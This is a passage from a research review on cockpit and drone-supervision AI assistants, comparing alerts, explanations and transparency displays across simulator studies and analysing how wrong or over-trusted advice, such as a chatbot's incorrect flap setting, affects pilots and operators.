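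The pauses had seemed long enough during the design work, when the pilots helped set them, but in the simulator the pilots found them too short for checking. Longer pauses would have kept them watching the countdown, so some suggested a button to start the assistant when they were ready. They also wanted to deal with the loss of thrust and the descent before the checklist. One worried that, while following the assistant, he could easily fail to notice that he had not armed the descent, much as the MD-88 captain missed the loss of his altitude capture.

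The interviews are more relevant to the minutes after a failure than to the first seconds. Engine overheating in cruise develops slowly, and the pilots saw no reason to hurry.

### Point, name or explain

In the first seconds, an assistant can direct attention, name the state of the aircraft or give a cause. When the long stall warning began on Air France 447, an assistant could have put a box around the nose attitude, displayed "Approaching stall", or added "nose-up input is increasing the angle of attack". The pilot only has to glance at the box. To use the stall message, he has to accept a description that may contradict what he believes, and to use the cause, he has to connect it with what his own hands are doing.

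Glancing at an instrument takes little time, but it helps only if the instrument is right. FOCUS prioritises important values that change quickly, so on flight 447 it would probably have directed the pilot to the false airspeed reading. In that case, naming the state as "Airspeeds disagree" would have been worth the extra reading time.

The tests give most support to directing pilots' attention, but the measured benefit is limited to where they look. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system that spoke prompts such as "check speed" when a pilot neglected an instrument. Five professional pilots looked more at the instruments it mentioned, but their flying did not clearly improve. Deviations from the correct speed grew slightly in easy scenarios, while heading accuracy tended to improve in harder ones. The Cranfield interviews support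 naming the state only in that pilots asked to be told the assistant's state. None of these tests shows that giving a cause helps in the first seconds.

Controlled tests of cockpit assistants exist for other tasks. Causse and colleagues describe HARVIS, which tells a pilot to abandon a poor approach. Seven pilots made more accurate and timely decisions with it than without it, but the comparison does not separate the effect of its advice from the effect of the reasons it gives. AdaptiveCoPilot adjusts its guidance to a pilot's measured mental workload. In a 2025 test, eight pilots completed preflight procedures faster, but the test included no startling events.

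The 2025 review by Causse and colleagues, who include some of FOCUS's designers, still cites only one test of FOCUS, the one with five pilots. It describes the pilots' feedback as positive and leaves out their doubts about whether FOCUS helped. The project behind FOCUS has since listed a second validation report, according to *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, a page on CORDIS, the European Commission's research service. Another assistant, AIR-DA, has also been tested in simulator flights, and CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* reports that the team was still evaluating its data on performance and acceptance.

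Samples of four and five pilots are too small to show that an assistant improves recovery. Even if all five pilots recovered with an assistant, the true recovery rate could be as low as 55 per cent, since 0.55<sup>5</sup> is about 0.05. If all four recovered, it could be as low as 47 per cent. Counting recoveries may also be too crude a measure, because all twenty of Landman's pilots recovered without an assistant.

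A better test would count how many pilots take each step that surprise disrupts. Suppose an assistant recovered half the loss in the most disrupted step, so that 55 per cent of surprised pilots started by pushing the nose down instead of 30 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need nearly 60 pilots with the assistant and as many without it. They could not easily use fewer pilots by testing each one both ways, because a pilot who has met the stall once will be harder to surprise with it again.

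## A proactive alerting agent against a chatbot in recreated accidents

*A Pilot Study*, a 2025 workshop paper by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, compared two AI assistants in simulated take-offs modelled on fatal accidents. It randomly assigned one assistant to each of 23 volunteer pilots, a far larger sample than in the tests of FOCUS and the Cranfield assistant. One assistant, LISA, issued short warnings without being asked, and the other was a chatbot that answered questions. Pilots with LISA did far better, but the assistants differed in so many ways that the result is weak evidence about explanations.

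### LISA and the chatbot

LISA (Lightweight Interaction and Storytelling Archive) reads the aircraft's position, airspeed, attitude and engine instruments from the simulator and compares them with reports of past accidents and near-accidents, using written rules and machine learning. It displays and speaks a brief alert. Scientia's *Artificial Intelligence in the Cockpit* (2025), a promotional article about LISA's developer, gives the example "Indicated airspeed unreliable, establish level flight." This alert names the state of the aircraft and recommends an action, but doesn't give a cause.

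The chatbot was Claude 3 Opus, a language model released in 2024. Before answering, it could look up passages in the aircraft's manual, flying lessons from YouTube and information about runways and airspace. Pilots could type or speak their questions. The researchers encouraged them to use the chatbot but did not require them to. The researchers also told the model which aircraft and airports were involved, but the paper does not mention connecting it to the instruments.

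The volunteers were about 50 years old on average, and most were private pilots. Each flew alone in Microsoft Flight Simulator, at a desk with a yoke, pedals and throttle levers. They knew they were evaluating an AI assistant in scenarios based on real accidents, but not which of the two systems they had. The researchers finalized the random assignment on the day of each test to allow for scheduling. The LISA group included the oldest pilot and the two least experienced, which probably put that group at a disadvantage.

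### A weak engine and a mountain departure

Both scenarios began at Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado. Pilots flew a fully loaded Beech G36, a single-engine light aircraft. At 39°C, the air was as thin as it normally is at 14,065 feet, and the aircraft could barely climb. Pilots could plan for as long as they liked, using the aircraft's handbook, charts, a web browser and an ordinary version of Claude. Their only practice was ten minutes in a simulated Cessna 172 near sea level.

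In the first scenario, the engine had partly failed before take-off, and pilots had one attempt, which they passed only if they rejected the take-off. The researchers then told them what the fault had been and reset the simulator with a healthy engine for the mountain departure. Pilots had to reach 14,500 feet, high enough to clear the terrain, and failed only if they crashed twice.

| Hazard | Cue the pilot could have used | What LISA did |
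|---|---|---|
| Partial engine failure | Tachometer at 2,500 rpm instead of 2,650 to 2,700 | Alert not quoted in the paper |
| Runway 09 leads uphill towards a box canyon | Charts and airport information | Warned against taking off from runway 09 |
| Flaps must be up for take-off | The 419-page handbook | Reminded the pilot to set the flaps |
| Raising the nose to climb faster can cause a stall | Airspeed | Gave a climb speed, then warned about airspeed |

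The wind made the choice of runway harder. It blew from the east at 10 knots, which favoured runway 09 because pilots normally take off into the wind. The safer choice was runway 27, the same strip used in the opposite direction.

### Who passed

| | Chatbot | LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected take-off with the weak engine | 0% | 80% |
| Reached 14,500 feet in the mountain departure | 36% | 100% |

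Every pilot in the chatbot group took off with the weak engine, lost control and hit the ground. These pilots had been told to expect a scenario based on an accident, but they still did not act on a tachometer reading 150 to 200 rpm too low.

The paper reports eleven pilots in the chatbot group, so four passed the mountain departure and seven failed. It does not state the size of the LISA group. Ten pilots would fit the reported 80 per cent, since that is eight of ten, but no whole number of pilots out of eleven or twelve makes 80 per cent. A group of ten would leave two of the 23 volunteers out of the results. They may have declined to fly, since Arnold and colleagues reported only pilots who chose to fly despite the conditions.

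This exclusion matters because a pilot who refuses an unsafe flight has made a good decision. If both missing pilots had the chatbot and declined to fly, counting them as safe would change the engine-failure result to 2 of 13 with the chatbot against 8 of 10 with LISA. Chance would still rarely produce such a difference (*p* = 0.003, Fisher's exact test). On the assumed group sizes, the mountain departure also shows a clear difference, with 4 of 11 for the chatbot against 10 of 10 for LISA (*p* = 0.004). A LISA group of five would also fit the percentages but would leave seven volunteers unaccounted for.

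The pilots with LISA also reached 14,500 feet in 10.8 per cent less time on average. Only four chatbot pilots reached that height, so the comparison group is very small. The paper does not report how many pilots in either group needed their second attempt.

LISA also received higher helpfulness ratings than the chatbot. The ratings broadly followed the pilots' performance, but some pilots gave the chatbot a middling score because they had hardly used it or did not want to offend the researchers. One inexperienced pilot deliberately ignored LISA, rated it 1 out of 5 and blamed it for failing to prevent the accidents. In these cases the ratings reflect the pilot's experience of the test more than the quality of the advice.

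### The wrong flap setting

Only two of the eleven chatbot pilots used the chatbot during the mountain departure. Both received wrong advice about the flaps, the wing panels that add lift and drag, and both crashed. Most training aircraft take off better with flaps slightly extended, so many pilots learn to set them that way. The G36 handbook required flaps up in these conditions. The chatbot had this handbook among its documents but still applied the usual rule for trainers.

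The advice was a false confirmation because it agreed with a mistaken belief about partial flaps and removed the doubt that might have led the pilot to check. In Wen's algebra, the mismatch was zero because the machine and the pilot made the same error, so a pilot who held that belief would have felt no automation surprise at the answer.

How much weight should a pilot give to such agreement? Suppose the pilot is 60 per cent sure that partial flaps are right and asks an adviser who is right nine times out of ten. If the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the pilot's, agreement should raise the pilot's confidence to

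(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.93.

But a chatbot that recommends partial flaps for every light aircraft will agree whether the pilot is right or wrong, so its agreement isn't evidence, and the pilot should still be only 60 per cent sure. Such a chatbot could be right about nine aircraft in ten, and so have a good average score despite this problem.

An explanation could easily have made this worse. "Partial flaps shorten the take-off run" is a sensible general reason that would have sounded familiar to the pilot. The review in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make a model's advice seem more credible, and that people are especially likely to skip checking automated advice under mental load. Doubt alone may not protect them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people did quizzes,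 summaries and trip planning with a language model seeded with plausible false information. Participants who relied most on the model accepted false information despite hesitating.

A more useful answer would have addressed the belief directly:

*G36 handbook: flaps UP for this take-off. The usual trainer setting does not apply.*

This is a contrastive explanation, which the designer can prepare because the mistake is predictable. The handbook reference also gives the pilot something to check before take-off. Nobody tested such a message, and it would help only if the software had found the right passage.

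The two crashes are only weak evidence against the chatbot. Five of the nine pilots who did not use it in the mountain departure also crashed, and there is a 38 per cent chance that two pilots picked at random from the eleven would both be among the seven who crashed. Arnold and colleagues say that most pilots began with the same wrong assumption about flaps, so these two might have extended them without asking. The chatbot's answer plausibly contributed, because the wrong setting reduced the aircraft's performance, but the counts are not enough to establish that it caused the crashes. Scientia links the flap advice to "several accidents", but the paper attributes only two to the chatbot.

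Arnold and colleagues attribute the nine pilots' disuse of the chatbot to frustration and loss of trust after the engine failure. Many pilots complained that its answers were too long. But they were also hand-flying an unfamiliar aircraft close to the ground, and some may have had no attention left for a conversation.

### What the comparison leaves open

The study had no group without an assistant. The nearest substitute is the nine pilots who ignored the chatbot in the mountain departure, four of whom passed. That is well below the 100 per cent pass rate with LISA (*p* = 0.01, if ten pilots used LISA), which suggests that LISA improved on unaided flying as well as avoiding the harm done by bad chatbot advice. The comparison is imperfect because these pilots chose not to use the chatbot, and an earlier crash with it may have affected how they flew.

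LISA and the chatbot differed in timing, length, accuracy and content. LISA also received the engine speed, which was the decisive information in the engine failure. A chatbot without instrument data could have helped only if the pilot had noticed something odd and described it. The result therefore fits the view that a system must help pilots notice problems without being asked, as messages that explain an autopilot's mode changes do. But the pilots may have needed only the alert, and the study cannot show whether an explanation would have helped them further.

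Researchers could separate these effects by giving both assistants the same facts and varying whether the message appears unasked or on request and whether it includes a reason. This would give four groups, and a fifth would fly with no assistant. For the engine failure, the short message could be "Reject take-off" and the longer one "Engine 150 rpm below normal: reject take-off". If the two unasked messages worked equally well, the benefit would come from the warning, and designers could leave the reason for later.

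The scenarios also included no ordinary flight on which LISA should have stayed silent, and no false alert that pilots should have rejected. A device that advised rejecting every take-off would have scored 100 per cent in the engine failure scenario. The study therefore does not measure LISA's false alarms or whether pilots would over-rely on it. This would matter in service, since rejecting a take-off late in the run because of a faulty tachometer can itself cause an accident.

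LISA works by comparing flights with accident reports, but the paper does not say whether the researchers removed the reports on these two accidents from its archive. If they stayed in, LISA already had descriptions of the accidents it was tested on. It might do less well with a fault that no earlier report describes, such as a first failure of new software. Its developer has a commercial interest in the results, because according to Scientia the team is turning LISA into a line of products called "First Officer".

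The researchers told pilots not to use the autopilot. The pilots missed an engine fault and misjudged runways, flaps and climb, but they never faced an unannounced change of automation mode, so the experiment did not test whether an assistant of this kind helps with one. It might help if it could read the mode and recognise a dangerous pattern, such as HOLD with idle thrust on a low approach.

### Newer models and the aircraft's handbook

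Claude 3 Opus is an old model, and a newer one might well answer the flap question correctly. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 more recent models could carry out emergency procedures for two light aircraft, the Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. The models read instruments and set switches in a simulated cockpit while an imaginary captain flew. Each model attempted all 73 tasks three times. A run succeeded only if the model achieved every goal in the procedure without breaking a safety rule.

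The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6 per cent of runs and broke a safety rule in 2.7 per cent, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 53.4 per cent of the tasks. A pilot could therefore see the assistant handle an emergency correctly in training and then omit a step when the same emergency occurred in flight. Across all 12 models, two-thirds of the failed runs achieved the critical goals but left other parts of the procedure unfinished.

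Yuan and colleagues also read the reasoning in 557 failed runs by four of the other models. In 39 per cent of these runs, a model gave a reason for an action that contradicted the handbook. Some of the reasons recurred across models. During an engine fire in the Piper, for example, the handbook says to open the cowl flap, an adjustable vent on the engine compartment. Three of the four models closed it to cut off the fire's air, a mistake that appeared in 29 failed runs. All four models sometimes opened the Cessna's cabin vents to clear smoke while the fire warning was still on, although the handbook says to put the fire out first.

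These mistakes resemble the flap error because a reason that holds in general leads to the wrong action in a particular aircraft. They also seem to persist as models improve. Yuan and colleagues compared 20 tasks from the scenarios with shared reasons against 20 others that the weakest models had found equally hard. For every 10 percentage points of overall improvement between models, success rose by about 4 points on the tasks with shared reasons and 14 on the others. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40 per cent of runs on the tasks with shared reasons and 80 per cent on the others. Some of the difference in the trend comes from how the researchers chose the scenarios, which they did after examining the failures of four of the same models. GPT-5.6 Sol was not one of those four, so its gap is harder to explain this way.

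Asking a second model for confirmation would offer limited protection if both models relied on the same general rule. Their stated reasons might not reveal the error either, even if they were faithful. To notice it, pilots would need to compare those reasons with the aircraft's own requirement.

The benchmark applies less to a chatbot equipped with manuals, because the models were not given the emergency procedures and had to rely on their training. Giving them the right page might remove many of the errors, but Claude 3 Opus had the G36 manual and still gave the wrong flap setting. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often a person would catch a wrong reason, because no human pilots took part.

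### Tests in real cockpits

A test by Stanford University and the US Air Force comes closer to answering that. Their assistant runs on an iPad and searches checklists and manuals for guidance when a pilot reports a problem. *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) reports that 24 pilots at the Air Force's test pilot school flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, one with the assistant and one without, a comparison the LISA study lacked. The researchers set out to measure workload, decisions and the diagnosis of confusing system failures. In January 2026 they were still analysing the results and had a newer version of the assistant that could speak and process images.

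*LeRAAT* (2025) describes a related tool that gives advice without a question from the user. It takes flight data from a simulator, and when the aircraft's main warning or caution signal comes on, it retrieves relevant documents and uses a language model to write a short recommendation. Comparing this kind of tool with a chatbot that uses the same model could isolate the benefit of unprompted advice. However, a tool triggered by a warning light might not have responded to the recreated engine failure, where the tachometer reading was the only sign of trouble.

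Manufacturers' announcements give less evidence. In May, Airbus (2026) agreed with the French company Mistral AI to use its models for technical documents, engineering and possibly object recognition on board aircraft. Airbus's statement does not mention a cockpit chatbot, although Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* lists help for pilots among the aims. *SyberJet Unveils AI-Assisted Cockpit System* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the aircraft maker announced AI-assisted avionics for a single pilot in October. FOR-DEC AI, a system from Kairós Aeroespacial, is meant to help crews compare options and identify uncertainty. According to AVweb, the company says pilots will be able to trace the system's reasoning, but the report gives no test results. Mykel Kochenderfer, who leads the Stanford laboratory behind the Learjet assistant, told CNN in *AI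 is learning to fly airplanes* that such systems were promising but that the industry had "a long way to go" in hardening them.

Skylar, an assistant described by AIN (2025), could falsely confirm a pilot's expectation without being asked for advice. It transcribes radio calls and suggests what the pilot should read back to the controller. The pilot can then swipe to make the aircraft follow the instruction. Suppose the controller clears the aircraft to 4,000 feet, but the pilot expects 5,000 and the assistant also transcribes 5,000. The transcript would match what the pilot expected, and a swipe would send the aircraft to the wrong altitude unless the controller caught the incorrect readback. Testing the assistant only on random transcription errors would underestimate this danger, because pilots are more likely to notice an altitude they did not expect.

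## Drone operators who accepted explanations of wrong decisions

People who supervise search drones must judge reports about a scene they see only on video. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) tested what happens when such a report is wrong but comes with an explanation. Five of seven experts accepted a sighting of a person who was not there. The researchers concluded that explanations made automation bias worse, but their experiment had no comparison that could show this.

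### A search with four drones

The drones belonged to DroneResponse, a system for emergency searches. A human supervisor watches several drones on a map and their video streams in a panel beside it. The drones act without asking for approval. If the onboard software detects mist, rain or snow, the drone flies lower and slower so that its camera can still pick out people. If the software recognises a person, the drone stops searching and follows them. The drones can also return to base when the battery runs low and plan routes around no-fly zones, although the researchers had only mocked up the route planning.

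The system showed explanations without operators asking for them. A short label next to the drone on the map named the event and the drone's response, such as mist and a lower, slower flight. A longer box, which added video frames and the changes in speed and altitude, appeared only when the software's confidence in its decision fell below a set level.

The researchers recorded five simulated missions of about 90 seconds each. They simulated a drone's error by having it report an event that did not match the video. In one recording, for example, the software mistook an object on the ground for a person and the drone began to track it.

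| Explained events | Error | Mission status that online viewers perceived correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Person | No person there | 23% |
| Mist | None | 62.5% |
| Mist and person, short explanations | No mist there | 39.5% |
| Mist and person, long explanations | No mist there | 32% |
| Mechanical failure and new route | None | 49% |

Seventy-eight online workers without drone experience each watched one recording. The seven experts (pilots, developers and researchers) watched all five recordings. The experimenters paused the video after a drone's explanation and asked viewers to describe the situation. The online viewers' percentages come from multiple-choice questions about the conditions that triggered the drone's decision, its changes of speed and altitude, and the "fairness" of its actions. The paper lists these topics but not the questions' wording.

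The 23 per cent is the average share of correct answers, not the share of viewers who noticed the error. One mistaken belief could lead a viewer to give several wrong answers. For example, someone who thought the person was real would misidentify the trigger and probably also misjudge whether the drone had acted properly.

The experts were little better at spotting errors about mist. In the recording with short explanations, all seven confirmed the real person on the video, but only two noticed that the other drone had reported mist that did not exist.

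### Why a false sighting convinces

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suggest that people tend to agree with explanations, and cite earlier research in which explanations raised trust whether or not the system was right. They think time pressure made this worse.

The paper doesn't describe in detail why operators accepted these explanations, but a plausible reason is that an explanation is easier to check than the scene. "Tracking because a person was detected" is coherent, since a search drone should follow a person it has found. It is also faithful, because the detection did cause the tracking. An operator who checks only whether the reason fits the decision will find nothing wrong, because the explanation takes for granted that the shape on the ground is a person.

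The results only partly fit this account. In the recording with the false person, 81 per cent of online viewers examined the video stream or mentioned wanting to, compared with 83 per cent in the recording with real mist, so most of them were not ignoring the scene. The explanation may have influenced what they saw, or they may have been unable to make out the object. Of the 15 comments about objects being hard to recognise, ten came from viewers of the recording with the false person and only one from viewers of the recording with real mist.

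Time pressure explains the case of the false person less well. Only one viewer commenting on it complained that things happened too fast, and viewers rated the workload slightly lower than with the real mist (a median of 66 against 72.5).

### The missing comparison

Five of the seven experts accepted the false sighting, but every recording contained explanations, so there was no comparison group to test whether explanations worsened automation bias. The explanation helped two experts if all seven would have accepted the same sighting with only a "tracking" label, but it did harm if only three would have. Seven people are also too few for a precise estimate, since five out of seven gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from 29 to 96 per cent.

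The difference between 23 and 62.5 per cent does not show whether the explanations made acceptance more common, because the two recordings differed in the event and the video as well as in whether the drone was right. The results suggest that these explanations did not reliably enable people to reject a false sighting. Testing their effect on acceptance would require about 93 people in each group, if the true acceptance rates were 50 per cent without an explanation and 70 per cent with one.

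The study compares short and long explanations for the same two events. Among online viewers, 64 per cent understood both events and the drones' responses with short explanations, compared with 48 per cent with long ones. The paper does not give group sizes, but 78 people spread over five recordings makes about 16 each, so the difference is two or three people.

Accepting the sighting may have been a reasonable policy. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that relying on a system is appropriate if it can be expected to do better than the person, however a single case turns out. If the drone's detector is right nine times out of ten and the operator can hardly make out the object, accepting the sighting is sensible, especially since chasing a false one wastes some flying time, while ignoring a real one could lead to a death. The viewers had no accuracy figures with which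 to make that judgement.

### The redesign

In a preliminary exercise, 26 students watched an earlier version of the display, and 83 per cent could not understand or check all the simultaneous events. The researchers then put the event and the response together beside each drone, moved video frames into the explanation box, reserved that box for uncertain decisions, and added a blinking icon for emergencies that needed manual control.

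The main test used only the revised display, so it does not show how much the changes helped. The blinking icon did draw attention, since six of the seven experts noticed the mechanical failure and said they would take over.

The other changes have drawbacks. Some viewers looked at the frames in the box instead of the live video. The person in that recording was real, but after a false sighting the box would show the images that had misled the software. Hiding the box when confidence is high also removes this evidence when the software is confidently wrong, as it apparently was with the false person.

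After the test, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang proposed that an explanation of an uncertain sighting should encourage the operator to inspect the video and confirm or reject the sighting. They did not test this proposal, and it would not apply when the system reported a wrong sighting with high confidence.

### Mazes with a highlighted path

An explanation can reduce over-reliance if it makes the AI's answer easy to check. The best evidence comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which reports five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through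 a wall.

The highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, which people could solve easily, but reduced it in the largest, a 50 by 50 grid. Writing the same route out as "left, left, up, right" did not help, because following the words through the maze took too much work. In another experiment, people relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

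Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain. In a simplified form, let *q* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *L* the loss from following wrong advice, and *c* the cost of a check that always finds the error. Checking is worthwhile when

*qL* > *c*.

A highlighted route lowers *c*, the effort of checking the AI's advice, and a bonus raises *L*, the loss from accepting wrong advice. In the mazes, *q*, the probability that the AI was wrong, was 0.2, and participants had seen it fail during practice. If a cockpit assistant gave wrong advice once in a thousand cases, a check would have to take 1/200 of the effort to be worth making for the same loss. The loss in flight can be far greater, but a pilot who has never seen the assistant fail may treat *q* as zero, and then no check seems worthwhile.

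Over-reliance fell to zero when the display turned the route blue after it crossed a wall. However, only 15 people saw this version, so as many as 18 per cent of people might still follow a wrong suggestion at least once. A real system that could detect its own route crossing a wall could also reject the route, so this display is possible mainly for errors the software could avoid.

### Checking an answer is not the same as checking the best answer

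Fok argues more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. The paper lists 29 decision tasks from earlier studies and examines whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. It classifies the explanations in 24 tasks as not allowing verification. None of these tasks gave clear evidence that explanations helped the team outperform both the person and the AI, although in three the team did so with or without explanations. In the other five, explanations allowed verification and the team did better.

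That pattern is impressive, but it is not independent confirmation, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known and one of the five successes is the maze study.

Whether an answer can be verified also depends on the question. A highlighted route shows that an exit can be reached, but not that it is the nearest. Fok predicts that people choosing the nearest of three exits would need to see the shortest route to each. Similarly, when a pilot is advised to use Hanover airport, weather and runway data can show that it is usable, but a pilot who wants to know whether it is the best choice needs the same facts about Berlin, including the traffic.

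### Passages against arguments

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, directly compared evidence with argument by asking 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30 per cent of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third read an AI-written explanation.

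The paper reports the share of answers people accepted, *A*, and the share they judged correctly, *C*. With 30 per cent of answers wrong, the share of wrong answers they accepted is approximately

*f* = (*A* − *C* + 0.3) / 0.6.

The last two rows of the table use this estimate.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
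| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (estimated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The AI explanation was the quickest to use and the worst for catching errors, as it gave people little with which to check the answer. The paragraphs let people check the answer against the source, but people also rejected more right answers when using them. Because these effects offset each other, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and a study that reported only accuracy would not have shown that people caught fewer errors with the AI explanation.

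The experiment's design put the AI explanation at a disadvantage. The researchers instructed the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. Some of the gap may therefore come from that description, and a more balanced explanation might do better.

Other recent studies found similar results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Source citations and visible contradictions were associated with less over-reliance. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge an AI's answers to maths problems. The students were right 83.6 per cent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 per cent when they also saw the AI's reasoning. The difference is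 about four judgements out of 152, so the reasoning probably had little effect.

Zhu and colleagues also found, mostly using other AI models as judges, that errors were no easier to spot in the reasoning of more accurate models. Rewording the reasoning did not help either. Errors were easier to spot with information from outside the original answer, such as a fact-check or a comparison with other attempts at the same problem.

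A detailed explanation can also expose an error, if the recipient can see what the system is describing. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya et al., 2024), 39 passengers in a driving simulator heard spoken explanations of an automated car's actions. Specific explanations revealed mistakes in what the car had recognised that vague ones concealed. Passengers became more anxious as the specific explanations revealed more mistakes. The study measured passengers' feelings, not whether they caught the errors, but a display designed to keep people calm could make errors harder to find.

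### A check against a standby instrument

An invented example shows what a cheap check could look like in a cockpit. Suppose the captain's attitude display shows the aircraft banked 20 degrees to the left, while the first officer's shows the wings level. An assistant concludes that the captain's display is faulty. It could explain, "Captain's display faulty: reading changed too quickly." That is a credible reason, much like the general rule behind the wrong flap advice at Telluride, but the crew cannot easily test it. A more useful message would be:

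*Captain's attitude display faulty. Standby should show wings level.*

The standby attitude indicator is a small backup instrument, assumed here to have its own sensor. If it shows the wings level, two sources support the assistant's choice of display and one contradicts it. If it shows a 20-degree bank, the assistant has probably picked the wrong display. The pilot can check this at a glance without understanding how the assistant reached its conclusion.

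Nobody has tested this message. It fails if the instruments share a fault, as the iced probes on Air France 447 did. The check must also be able to prove the assistant wrong. A glance at the altimeter would be just as quick but nearly useless, because the altitude can stay steady for several seconds whichever attitude display is right.

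## Transparency experiments in which the automation fails

Cockpit tests with five or twenty pilots can rarely show what happens when an assistant is wrong, because few of their trials contain an error. Researchers studying operators of drones, ships and power stations have run larger experiments, and in many of them they make the automation fail on purpose. Most of these experiments vary transparency, which includes explanations. The results suggest that people who see more of the automation's workings usually accept correct advice more often, but do not reliably catch more of the wrong advice.

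### Seventeen experiments and a meta-analysis

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experimental studies from 2000 to January 2021 that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. Nine were on military tasks and two on civil aviation. The review counts results in each direction instead of calculating an average effect, because some of the papers reported hardly any statistics.

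In six of the studies, operators responded to proposals, such as a plan for using drones to defend a base. Transparency improved decisions in three of these studies and had no effect on them in a fourth. Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that operators accepted more right proposals and rejected more wrong ones. But they report separate gains for right and wrong proposals in only one of the three studies. For the other two, they report better overall accuracy, which could come entirely from operators accepting more right proposals.

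The review covers three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson that are closer to a pilot's job, because licensed nuclear operators had to supervise automation and step in when it failed. In the first two, the displays put information about the automation next to the equipment it controlled. Operators with these displays responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations and reported less workload. In the third, an automatic agent started up the whole plant and separate screens showed what it was doing. Operators with these screens detected fewer deviations and checked less. The reviewers suggest that the extra screens drew attention away from the plant.

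The second of these experiments also compared spoken messages that only named a fault with messages that gave the reason too. Operators rated their own awareness higher when they heard the reason. This is close to the comparison the LISA study lacked, but self-rated awareness is weak evidence that operators noticed anything.

A 2023 meta-analysis of transparency by Sargent, Walters and Wickens covered both normal operation and automation failures. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, report that the meta-analysis found a large benefit for accuracy, a medium one for speed and a significant increase in reliance. Later in the same paper, they call the effect on accuracy small to medium and the effect on reliance medium to large. By the usual convention, a small effect is 0.2 standard deviations and a large one 0.8, so the two descriptions of accuracy differ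 substantially. Neither description separates accuracy when the automation worked from accuracy when it failed. Greater reliance is welcome when the automation works but harmful when it fails.

### Advice on avoiding a collision

Pharmer and colleagues ran two experiments in which students steered a simulated ship while another approached. An aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The students then had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose. They knew that Caskade was imperfect, but not how often it was wrong.

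In the first experiment, 72 students received 32 recommendations to turn, four of which were wrong. The explanation came in the briefing, which said that Caskade considered the rules of navigation as well as safety and efficiency. The researchers compared the results with those of an earlier experiment in which Caskade did not consider the rules. Students followed 72 per cent of the right recommendations, compared with 66 per cent in the earlier experiment, and 68 per cent of the wrong ones, compared with 85 per cent.

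This is the pattern a designer would hope for, but both Caskade and what the students knew about it had changed between the two experiments, so the extra acceptance may have come from better advice. The paper is also inconsistent about the outcome. Steering became safer according to the discussion of the first experiment, but did not according to the general discussion.

The second experiment was a controlled comparison with 56 students. Half saw a percentage beside each recommendation showing Caskade's confidence in it. Eight of the 32 recommendations to turn were wrong. Students who saw the confidence percentage followed 60.6 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 76.2 per cent of the right ones. Those who did not see it followed 51.3 and 74.5 per cent. Neither difference between the groups was significant (*p* = 0.27 for wrong recommendations and 0.58 for right ones), so the confidence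 percentage did not clearly help students catch errors and may have had no effect.

One reason may be that the percentages understated how much Caskade's accuracy varied.

| Difficulty of the problem | Confidence shown | Recommendations that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 65–69% | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 (100%) |

Students would have had to learn that a figure of 67 per cent meant the advice was little better than chance and that 77 per cent meant it was certain to be right. Both groups already followed the advice less on hard problems, so they may also have been able to see for themselves what the figure showed.

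A student who followed every recommendation to turn would have been right 75 per cent of the time. The students were right at most 67 per cent of the time with the confidence figure and 68 per cent without it, because they rejected so much good advice. These upper limits assume that every rejection of wrong advice led to the correct turn.

Ships passed much closer together when participants rejected wrong advice (about 21 pixels apart) than when they followed it (56 to 58 pixels). Pharmer and colleagues do not explain this odd result. Caskade's advice counted as right or wrong based on a combined score for safety, efficiency and compliance with the rules, so rejecting wrong advice did not guarantee a safe distance.

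### Choosing between two drones

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), students at the University of Western Australia chose between two uninhabited vehicles on each of 150 missions, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicles. The importance of each criterion changed from mission to mission, and conditions such as rain altered the scores. An automated Recommender suggested one vehicle and was right 80 per cent of the time. Its errors were visible in its explanation.

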